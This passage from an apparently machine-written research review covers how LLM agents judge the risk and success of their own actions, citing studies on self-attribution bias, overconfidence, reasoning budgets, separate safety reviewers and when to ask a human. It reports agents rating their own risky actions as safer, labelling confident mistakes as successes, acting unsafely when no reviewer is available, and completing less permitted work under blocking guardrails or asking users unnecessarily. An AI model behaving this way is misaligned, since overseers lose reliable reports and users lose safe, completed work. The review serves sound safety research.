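*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from starting a fresh conversation for full reviews. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines errors found with false alarms. Reviews in a fresh conversation scored 28.6 and single reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1, a difference small enough to be chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7.

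Song excluded one run of the single reviews because its records might not be unedited model output. Including it would have made the advantage of a fresh conversation statistically significant. The small benefit is also compatible with the results on self-attribution bias, because the errors were not the model's own, and Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is usually weaker for work the model did not produce.

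The type of task may matter as well. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were less willing than a fresh model to accept a correction to their own draft when a program had already confirmed the correction was right. It found little or no such reluctance. Risk ratings depend much more on the model's judgment, because a program usually can't confirm in advance that an action is safe.

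### More reasoning and the same bias

Khullar and colleagues also varied the thinking budget of Claude Sonnet 4 while it rated the security risk of insecure code. This is the most direct evidence available on whether longer deliberation makes a model's ratings of its own actions more reliable. At each budget B, the bias is:

bias(B) = average risk rating in a fresh conversation − average risk rating as the model's own action

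Changing the budget had no consistent effect on this difference. The researchers conclude that the bias doesn't simply come from too little deliberation.

The bias can stay the same even if reasoning changes both ratings. In a hypothetical example, a model with a small reasoning budget rates the risk of some insecure code at 7 in a fresh conversation and at 4 when rating it as its own work. With a large budget, the ratings are 9 and 6. The bias is 3 points both times, but an agent that stops at ratings of 5 or higher would run its own code with the small budget and stop with the large one. Both ratings could also fall together, which would make the agent less safe. The test therefore shows that a larger budget doesn't reliably fix the bias, but not whether more reasoning makes the ratings more accurate overall.

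The researchers write in their paper that the bias weakens with longer reasoning "in some cases", but they omit this qualification in their LessWrong post. The paper's wording fits better with the finding that the reasoning budget had no consistent effect.

They suggest that longer reasoning might weaken the bias by making the action look less like the model's own. In their later-turn tests, the model sees its earlier code but not the reasoning that produced it. Code written after a long chain of thought might differ more from what the model would have written without one, so the model might find it harder to recognise as its own. Reasoning would then reduce the bias without making the model any better at checking its work.

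The timing of the model's reasoning also matters. In the same-turn format, a reasoning model thinks before it writes either the code or the rating, so it could use the extra budget to plan the code and then rate it with little further thought. An agent that reasons again after seeing the finished action might behave differently.

The evidence covers one model from 2025 and one kind of task, and it includes no measurements of actual harm. The ratings were points on a severity scale, so they can't be used to assess calibration. The result also doesn't show whether longer reasoning pushed individual ratings towards the ends of the scale, as it did with the harm scores of text classifiers.

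Chen and colleagues found a more hopeful sign in two models specially trained in reasoning. GPT-oss-20b pointed out 77% of the mistakes in its own earlier reasoning, and moving the mistaken claim to another position did not change this rate significantly. Qwen3-30B pointed out 53%, and improved only when the claim was moved to memory. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers did not list as a reasoning model, also pointed out 53%, but its rate rose by 37 to 40 percentage points when the claim was moved to any other position.

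Models with reasoning training may therefore depend less on where a claim appears. But each result comes from only 30 problems, and the models differ in much more than reasoning training. Chen and colleagues also counted only explicit corrections. Models often reached the right answer without one, so the count may leave out mistakes they detected.

### Predicting success before, during and after the work

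Kaddour and colleagues found coding agents overconfident on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which on average require changes to 107 lines across about four files. One agent did the work, and another built on the same model estimated the probability of success. The second agent could read files but not run tests.

It made estimates at several stages. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After the work, it reviewed the finished patch, meaning the set of code changes. In a separate version of this review, the instructions told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate. These were the average predictions:

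| Model | True success rate | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

All three models were far too optimistic both before and after the work. Across all methods, they gave 62% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, but gave only 11% of successful attempts less than a 30% chance. An agent that asks for help when it expects to fail would therefore rarely ask when it needs to.

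*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents' stated confidence is higher than their success rate, and suggests that an agent committed to an action has a reason to defend it. This could contribute to the results of Kaddour and colleagues, but it can't be the main explanation, because their models were already about as optimistic before any agent had written a patch.

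The estimates were also poor at separating success from failure:

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC at 75% | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before the work did slightly better than ordinary reviews in all three models, although the reviewers had more information. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on an exact setting it could not look up. After reading a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

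Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. It fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more when it went on to succeed, so the drop does not seem to reflect growing awareness of difficulty. By the 75% point, Claude's average estimate was below its true success rate, but it rose back to 61% when the finished patch was reviewed. Confidence seems to have depended more on whether the reviewer saw a finished patch than on whether the work was correct.

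Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in some models. They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after each step of 499 programming tasks. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Each model gave its estimates in the same conversation where it did the task, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate observer. The difference in results fits with self-attribution bias, but the studies also used different models and tasks.

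Newer models have shown more encouraging results when assessing their actions afterwards. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 simulated household tasks at high reasoning effort. Before each task, the model predicted which parts it would complete, and afterwards it reported which parts it had completed. Both times, it also gave a probability that its answer was exactly right. All eight models were more accurate afterwards than beforehand. They could see the final state of the room, whereas the code reviewers could not run the tests that decided whether a patch worked.

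The models were still overconfident, with expected calibration errors from 0.09 to 0.35 in their final reports. They also often failed to detect when something they had achieved was undone. In one task, the simulator made a DeepSeek model drop a mop it had picked up, and the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing relevant had changed. An agent that misses such losses might also miss damage it has caused. But Yang and colleagues ran every model at the same effort level, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning would help.

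### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Instructing reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points in all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The instruction works similarly to asking people for a reason against their own answer. In one example, a one-line fix was supposed to make a website return an extra piece of information, but it failed. A reviewer without this instruction had given the fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after following the code further and finding that another function would still leave the information out.

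Lower estimates help identify which patches to check only if the estimates fall more for failed patches than for successful ones. For GPT, they fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones. The instruction therefore made GPT more pessimistic overall without helping it find the failures, and its AUROC fell slightly. Estimates fell more on failed patches for Gemini (18 points versus 5) and Claude (16 versus 8), which suggests real improvement, but neither difference was statistically significant.

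A simple correction called Platt scaling calibrated GPT's estimates much better than the bug-finding instruction did. It uses past results to fit a curve that converts a model's estimates into probabilities. This reduced the expected calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the instruction. However, the correction did not help identify which patches would fail.

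Combining the estimates from before and after the work had a similar drawback. Taking the lower of the two improved GPT's calibration but not its AUROC. Taking the higher one gave the best AUROC for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but made both models more overconfident. Ranking patches and producing reliable probabilities could therefore require different methods, although the sample was too small to settle which ranking method is best.

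### Why preference for one's own work doesn't explain it

The reviewers might have been overconfident because they recognised patches from their own model. To check this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini each review 25 patches from their own model and 25 from the other. GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

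Both reviewers gave higher ratings to GPT's patches, and GPT also solved more of the 100 tasks. Its patches may therefore have been better, although the researchers describe GPT's result as self-preference. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouring their own work can't explain the overall result.

Self-attribution bias is also an unlikely explanation, because the reviewers saw each patch in a separate conversation. Khullar and colleagues used a similar fresh-conversation format, but AUROC was 0.99 in their experiment and between 0.51 and 0.58 for ordinary reviews here. The SWE-bench Pro tasks require larger changes, so the failures may have been harder to spot, even in a fresh conversation.

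Because success and harm are separate questions, correcting an agent's predictions of success shouldn't replace testing its risk ratings.

### Reasoning did not fix predictions of success

Barkan and colleagues expected reasoning models to predict their success more accurately, because training in reasoning might teach them to notice and correct mistakes. But the four reasoning setups they tested did about as well as the non-reasoning ones or worse. Most of the comparisons were between different models, but GPT-5.1 ran both with and without reasoning. Its final estimates separated success from failure significantly better than its first ones when it ran without reasoning, but not when it ran at medium reasoning effort. OpenAI's o1, which always reasons, did improve, so the results don't show that reasoning prevents a model from learning as it works.

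The researchers also tested whether overconfidence affects decisions. In a simulation, models could accept or decline paid programming jobs, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. Their choices were broadly reasonable given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. More accurate estimates would probably have led to better decisions here. The researchers had to turn reasoning off for this test because a reasoning model could have solved the job before giving its estimate.

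A larger experiment with agents also found little effect. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues had agents use specialised scientific models, for example to estimate the distances of galaxies or predict the structure of RNA. They compared agents that wrote no reasoning, agents that wrote reasoning at each step but then discarded it, and agents that kept all their reasoning. In some versions, the agent also had to predict its own score.

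On average, the agents predicted higher scores than they achieved, and reasoning had "virtually no effect" on the size of this error. The comparison covers three sizes of Qwen3.5 model and many combinations of instructions and time limits. But it only compares runs with and without reasoning, so it doesn't measure the effect of reasoning for longer. It also excludes runs in which the agent didn't submit an answer in time.

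Instructing the agents to verify their work did not make their predicted scores much more accurate either. In about three quarters of the runs, the agents checked only whether the answer was in the right format, and stronger instructions barely changed this. The error in their predicted scores fell sharply when they had a tool that compared their answer with the correct one. Agents in real use won't have the correct answer to compare against, but they can often run a test or inspect a file.

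## When and how an agent should assess its own action

An agent can rate the risk of an action before it has a plan, at the end of planning, after it has acted, or in a fresh conversation that contains the proposed action but not the reasoning behind it. Researchers have mostly tested these options one at a time and on different tasks, so any ranking of them is partly inference.

### Four times to assess

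| When the agent assesses | What the assessor knows | Bias this invites | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planning | The request and the type of action | Harmless and dangerous versions of an action get the same rating | One short rating, but more unnecessary questions |
| After planning, in the same reasoning | The exact action and everything found while planning | The rating may defend the plan | A few extra tokens |
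| After acting | The action and its visible results | The agent may be lenient towards its own work | Little computing, but too late to prevent harm |
| In a fresh context, before acting | The exact action and whatever the developer passes on | The assessor may lack important facts, and may share the agent's blind spots | Another model call for each action |

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. Before planning, the agent can rate the risk of "deleting files from a shared drive" while it has no plan to defend. But it doesn't yet know which files it will delete, and the risk may depend almost entirely on that.

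In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details matter. They stopped agents partway through tasks and looked at the next action. In one task, the agent has to turn off smart-home devices. At the start, it can recognise only that some may be unsafe to turn off. Once it has retrieved the list, it can see that the devices include a refrigerator and a security camera. The researchers also wrote pairs of scenarios with the same goal, where the agent could safely do what the user asked in only one version. The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way existed and in 27% to 40% when it didn't. A rating based only on the type of action couldn't distinguish the two versions.

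The results of Tang and colleagues don't clearly favour early ratings. The models that recognised nearly all risky actions in short abstract descriptions recognised only 78% on average when they read the full record of what an agent had done. But Tang and colleagues wrote the descriptions from runs that had already gone wrong, and included what the agent had failed to check. An agent that hasn't started planning can't know which check it will skip. Every case was also risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

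Developers can also train a model to judge safety before it reasons. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models became less safe only when they used a chain of thought. Its method trains them to make a safety decision first, by learning from the decisions of a safer model, such as one with its reasoning switched off. This made the models much safer and largely preserved their reasoning ability. But a model can judge a harmful request this early because it can read the whole request before it reasons. An agent can't assess its own command at that point because it hasn't written it yet.

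Of the assessments an agent can make before acting, the one at the end of planning is the best informed, because the agent knows the exact command and has seen the results of any checks. It is also among those that need the least computation. However, it is the most prone to rationalization, because the agent rates the plan just after writing the arguments for it.

After acting, the agent may be able to see what changed, which can make its judgment more accurate. An assessment at this point is useful if the agent can undo the action or if developers want to learn from the result, but it can't save a folder that the agent has already permanently deleted.

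A fresh context removes the agent's arguments but can also remove its evidence. An assessor that sees only the delete command won't know that the agent found a backup, but one that sees the whole chain of thought may accept the agent's excuses. A sensible compromise is to give the assessor the command, the user's instructions and the original tool results, but not the agent's reasoning.

Checking every action separately can greatly increase an agent's token use. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a separate model call to forecast the consequences of each proposed action and blocked those it classified as dangerous. With this check, agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens on digital office tasks and 3.2 times as many on simulated household tasks. A developer could reduce token use by having a quick early rating determine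 which actions need a separate review, so that actions such as reading a file can skip it.

### When to ask a human

Suppose that asking a human costs 5 units of time and delay, and that the harm would cost 200. If the human catches every problem, asking always costs 5. Going ahead costs an average of 200p, where p is the probability of harm. The agent should therefore ask when:

200p > 5, or p > 2.5%

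The agent rates the type of action at 10% before planning and the finished plan at 1%. The threshold lies between the two ratings, so the decision depends on which one is right:

| Correct rating | Expected loss from going ahead | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 5 | Ask |
| 1% | 2 | 5 | Go ahead |

Going ahead when the risk is really 10% costs 15 units more than asking. Asking when the risk is really 1% wastes only 3. If w is the probability that the 10% rating is the right one, the overall risk is:

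p = 0.10w + 0.01(1 − w)

This is above 2.5% whenever w is above one sixth, so the agent should ask unless it is more than five-sixths sure that the lower rating is right. Averaging the two ratings, as researchers did for text classifiers with and without reasoning, gives 5.5%, so the agent would still ask.

Human reviewers also miss problems. If they catch only a share c of them, the threshold becomes 2.5%/c. With reviewers who catch half, the agent should ask only when the risk is above 5%. At a risk of 10%, the expected loss from asking would be 5 + 10 = 15, still less than the 20 from going ahead. Approval fatigue can lower c, so each unnecessary question may make later ones less useful.

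### A lower rating needs a new observation

If the agent learned no new facts while planning and the 10% rating was right, it has no reason to use the 1% rating. It may have written that the folder looks old and that people rarely need such files, but it could have said the same about most deletions before it started planning.

If the agent found a verified backup, the lower rating may be right. By Bayes' rule, lowering the risk from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 1% (odds of 1 to 99) requires an observation that is 11 times as likely before a harmless deletion as before a harmful one. Getting below the 2.5% threshold takes a ratio of about 4.3. A backup that someone has successfully restored could easily be strong enough evidence, but a folder named "backup" probably isn't.

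A backup can reduce the loss from a mistake without making the mistake less likely. The agent may still have a 10% chance of deleting the wrong folder, but the loss might be 20 units instead of 200 because the folder can be restored. The expected loss is then 2 units, and the agent can go ahead without changing its 10% estimate. If it lowered both the probability and the loss because of the backup, it would count the backup twice.

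If an agent lowers its risk rating, it should name the observation that justifies the change. If it can't, the system should use the higher rating to decide. The observation can be a tool result, or a detail of the exact command that the agent could not have considered in its early rating. It can also be something the agent worked out from information it already had, as long as the agent points to the relevant line of a script or instruction.

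The rule treats falls and rises differently because, in this example, wrongly lowering the rating is five times as bad as wrongly failing to lower it. The proposed rule for ending a chain of thought early needs a similar precaution, since it can return a confidence level that the system has just found to be too high. Always keeping the higher rating will overstate the average risk, so developers should record both ratings and use the higher one only to decide whether to ask.

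Recording the agent's risk ratings both before and after planning also makes it possible to compare their averages. If actions of this type cause harm 10% of the time, the ratings should average 10% at both points. So if planning lowers nine out of ten ratings to 1%, the tenth should rise to 91%.

An agent can invent an observation, so a program should check that the named result appears in the tool records. The observation must also be relevant to the harm. Aggarwal shows that models are more willing to act when given official-looking but uninformative data. Twelve models acted as financial analysts and could forecast whether a share price would rise, search the web, or decline to answer because nobody could know. They made a forecast in 24.5% of cases when given little data, 37.6% when given a full panel of market indicators, and 36.8% when every number in the panel was false for that date.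 An agent could similarly justify a lower risk rating by citing a real log that has nothing to do with the folder.

### Judging before acting

In the forecasting experiment described at the start of the report, Aggarwal also tested an instruction that told the models to first classify whether the answer to the question could be known, and then decide what to do.

With the full panel, the models said in 90% of cases that the answer could not be known. After saying so, they almost never made a forecast. They did in 0.9% of cases with the panel alone, and in 4 of 910 cases (0.4%) when Aggarwal combined the results with and without the panel. The instruction reduced forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, while a similarly long instruction to "be thorough and diligent" reduced them only to 47.6%.

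Most of the remaining forecasts seem to have come from cases in which the models judged that the answer could be known. If the published percentages describe the same responses, the models made forecasts in more than nine out of ten of those cases. Their actions therefore followed their judgments closely, including the wrong ones. This means an agent's early judgment of "safe" could be as hard to reverse as a correct judgment of "dangerous".

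The experiment shows that making a judgment before acting can change the action. It doesn't show that judging before is better than judging after, because models never classified the question after choosing. The instruction may also have worked partly by suggesting the cautious answer. In early trials, Aggarwal found that wording such as "50 = coin flip" alone suppressed the forecasts.

These questions also differ from risk judgments because they concern financial predictions and declining was always correct, whereas an agent has to go ahead with most commands and stop at a few. Encouragingly, the instruction did not measurably worsen the models' performance on questions they could answer, but the experiment included no harmful actions.

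An agent could still use reasoning to judge an action early, by thinking about the type of action before it starts planning. Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unpredictable questions. When the response format left room for reasoning, the model made no forecasts on the original 40 cases, and its accuracy on answerable questions in other tests was 89% to 99%. When the format left no room for reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions was 46% to 78% across several trained versions. The tests also used different sets of questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

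### From a judgment to a decision

A good rating is useful only if it affects what the agent does. Aggarwal gave six models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and asked them to rate how much of an edge they had in predicting each answer. A simple cut-off on these ratings identified the answerable questions with 83.7% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices. The cut-off was the one that worked best on these questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

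Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, looked for the same gap in how agents choose their next action. They tested 17 fast systems, which pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1. For each situation, they asked each system to choose the next action and, separately, to answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked. In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong choices came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

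This doesn't prove that the systems knew everything they needed, because the questions may have missed an important fact. Some choices marked wrong were also as good as the official answer. For a cleaner test, Li and colleagues created 1,200 situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules fully determined the correct action.

JEV, one of the fast systems, chose correctly 79.1% of the time when given the full history and 100% when given only the facts. Adding its earlier answers to the history raised its accuracy to 96.8%. When a program applied the rules to those answers, accuracy reached 99.6%. GPT-6.1 gained almost nothing from seeing its earlier answers (92.8% to 93.1%), because most of its errors came from misreading the facts, and those answers repeated the same misreadings.

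The 2.5% threshold is an explicit rule of this kind. The agent can supply the probability, and a program can do the multiplication and determine whether to ask. The program can't correct a bad probability or detect a missing fact. In more realistic situations, JEV's own answers raised its accuracy by only 2.1 points, and showing it the questions without the answers raised it nearly as much.

Careful models can also check with the user too often. In customer-service tasks where the correct step was to use a tool, usually to make a change the user had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 replied to the user instead in 16.7% of cases. A second question adds another 5 units of cost, and it leaves the risk unchanged unless it could reveal something new.

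*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* describes a more direct test of a threshold for asking for clarification. In simulated shopping and household tasks, half of the requests left out an important detail, such as a colour or a destination. After reasoning but before naming an action, each agent rated on a scale from 0 to 1 how incomplete the request was. If the rating was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask. It separately rated its confidence in the action.

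A single confidence rating can't show whether an agent is unsure about the user's wishes or about its own plan. Across five models, separating the two improved the average F1 score for asking at the right time from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks, compared with agents that gave only one rating. A risk assessment may need the same separation, because a human can answer "Do you need this folder?" but may not know whether a script will delete the wrong one.

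The best threshold varied widely. For GPT-5.1, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced the share of incomplete household requests it asked about from 48% to 4%. For GLM-4.7, raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the share on shopping tasks from 64% to 83%. A higher threshold can't produce more questions unless the ratings change. Some of the change may be chance, because each threshold required a new run. The models may also have adjusted their ratings to the threshold, which was included in their instructions. Developers can prevent this adjustment by having the program apply the threshold without telling the model what it is.

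Asking agents for the two separate ratings instead of a single confidence rating lowered average task success slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%. For GPT-5.1 on a set of realistic website tasks, however, success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. The paper suggests that the agents spent part of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and had less left for the task. Long risk assessments within the same reasoning could have a similar effect.

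Even a carefully placed rating can be systematically too high or too low. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a record of the model's past tasks. When the model finishes a new task and states its confidence, the system finds 50 similar tasks on which it was similarly confident and calculates what share succeeded. It then shows the model some of these cases, asks for a new confidence level, and averages that with the share that succeeded.

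On AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out in everyday apps, this raised the average AUROC for predicting success from 0.72 to 0.86. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, discarding the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest from 80.5% to 89.2%. The highest possible figure was 89.4%, so nearly all the discarded attempts had failed. The gains were smaller where stated confidence already predicted success well. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of programming tasks, AUROC rose only from 0.794 to 0.796.

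The outcomes in the record must come from an independent source. Labels from a separate model preserved most of the benefit when 91% of them matched the correct labels. When a model labeled its own outcomes, the results were worse than with no outcome labels, because it marked its confident mistakes as successes.

Developers could keep a similar record of how often actions an agent rated as having a 1% risk did harm. Fifty cases would be enough to expose a large error. If the true risk were 10%, the chance of seeing no harm in 50 actions would be 0.5%. But if it were 2.5%, that chance would be 28%, so developers couldn't reliably distinguish a 1% risk from one at the threshold. The record would also have gaps, because when a human stops an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

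### What researchers have tested on harm

Only some of these recommendations have support from experiments on dangerous requests or actions:

| Recommendation | Closest test | Did it involve harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Review the proposed action separately before it runs | Agents in simulated risky tasks | Yes |
| Rate the action in a fresh context | Risk ratings of insecure code and computer actions | Yes, but without measuring how often harm occurred |
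| Make a safety decision before reasoning | Harmful requests to chatbots | Yes, but not with agents' actions |
| Average ratings made with and without reasoning | Classification of harmful texts | Yes, but not with agents' actions |
| Tell the reviewer to look for bugs | Predictions of whether code would work | No |
| Make a judgment before choosing an action | Financial predictions | No |
| Let a program apply the decision rule | Choices of the next step in simulated tasks | No |
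| Rate uncertainty about the request separately | Incomplete shopping and household requests | No |
| Correct ratings using past outcomes | Success at reasoning, coding and agent tasks | No |
| Keep the higher rating unless a new observation justifies a lower one | None; it follows from the cost calculation and the evidence on rationalization | No |

Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for separate reviews. They used a second copy of the agent's model as a reviewer, which turned the agent's record into a short abstract description and then criticised each proposed action. The agent revised the action until the reviewer accepted it or the attempts ran out. Averaged over eight models, the share of completely safe runs was 14% for ordinary agents, 45% for agents with safety instructions and 69% for agents with the reviewer. All the test cases were risky, so these figures don't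 show how many harmless actions the reviewer would have blocked.

Zhao and colleagues found less consistent benefits with newer models. On digital office tasks, blocking actions based on forecasts raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three completed less of their work. When agents could treat the forecasts as advice, two models became safer and two less safe. On household tasks, blocking raised the share that Gemini 3.7 Flash completed safely from 20% to 33% but lowered it for the other three models.

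The improvements didn't always come from better judgments of risk, since an agent can also break fewer rules by doing very little. When the researchers replaced the forecasts for Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by 3.5 points, but it completed less of its work. With reversed forecasts, it scored 90.1 for safety and only 13.7 for task completion.

A separate review can also give false reassurance. In one run, an agent proceeded without further checks after a forecast of zero risk. Even testing each action first in an isolated copy of the environment gave Qwen3.5-27B about the same safety score as the forecasts did, and the model still broke rules later in its tasks. An observation that justifies a lower risk rating for one command may not justify a lower rating for the whole plan.

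The decision to ask also depends on whether anyone is available to answer. Shang and colleagues changed their scenarios so that nobody could review an action before it took effect. Models then acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases they had handled safely in the original version. In one scenario, models had withheld customers' personal data from outsiders, but shared it once the user had approved this in advance and was no longer available. If the loss from waiting for a reply is 40 units instead of 5, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 2.5% to 20%. That could justify taking some extra risk but, as with a deadline, not rating the risk lower.
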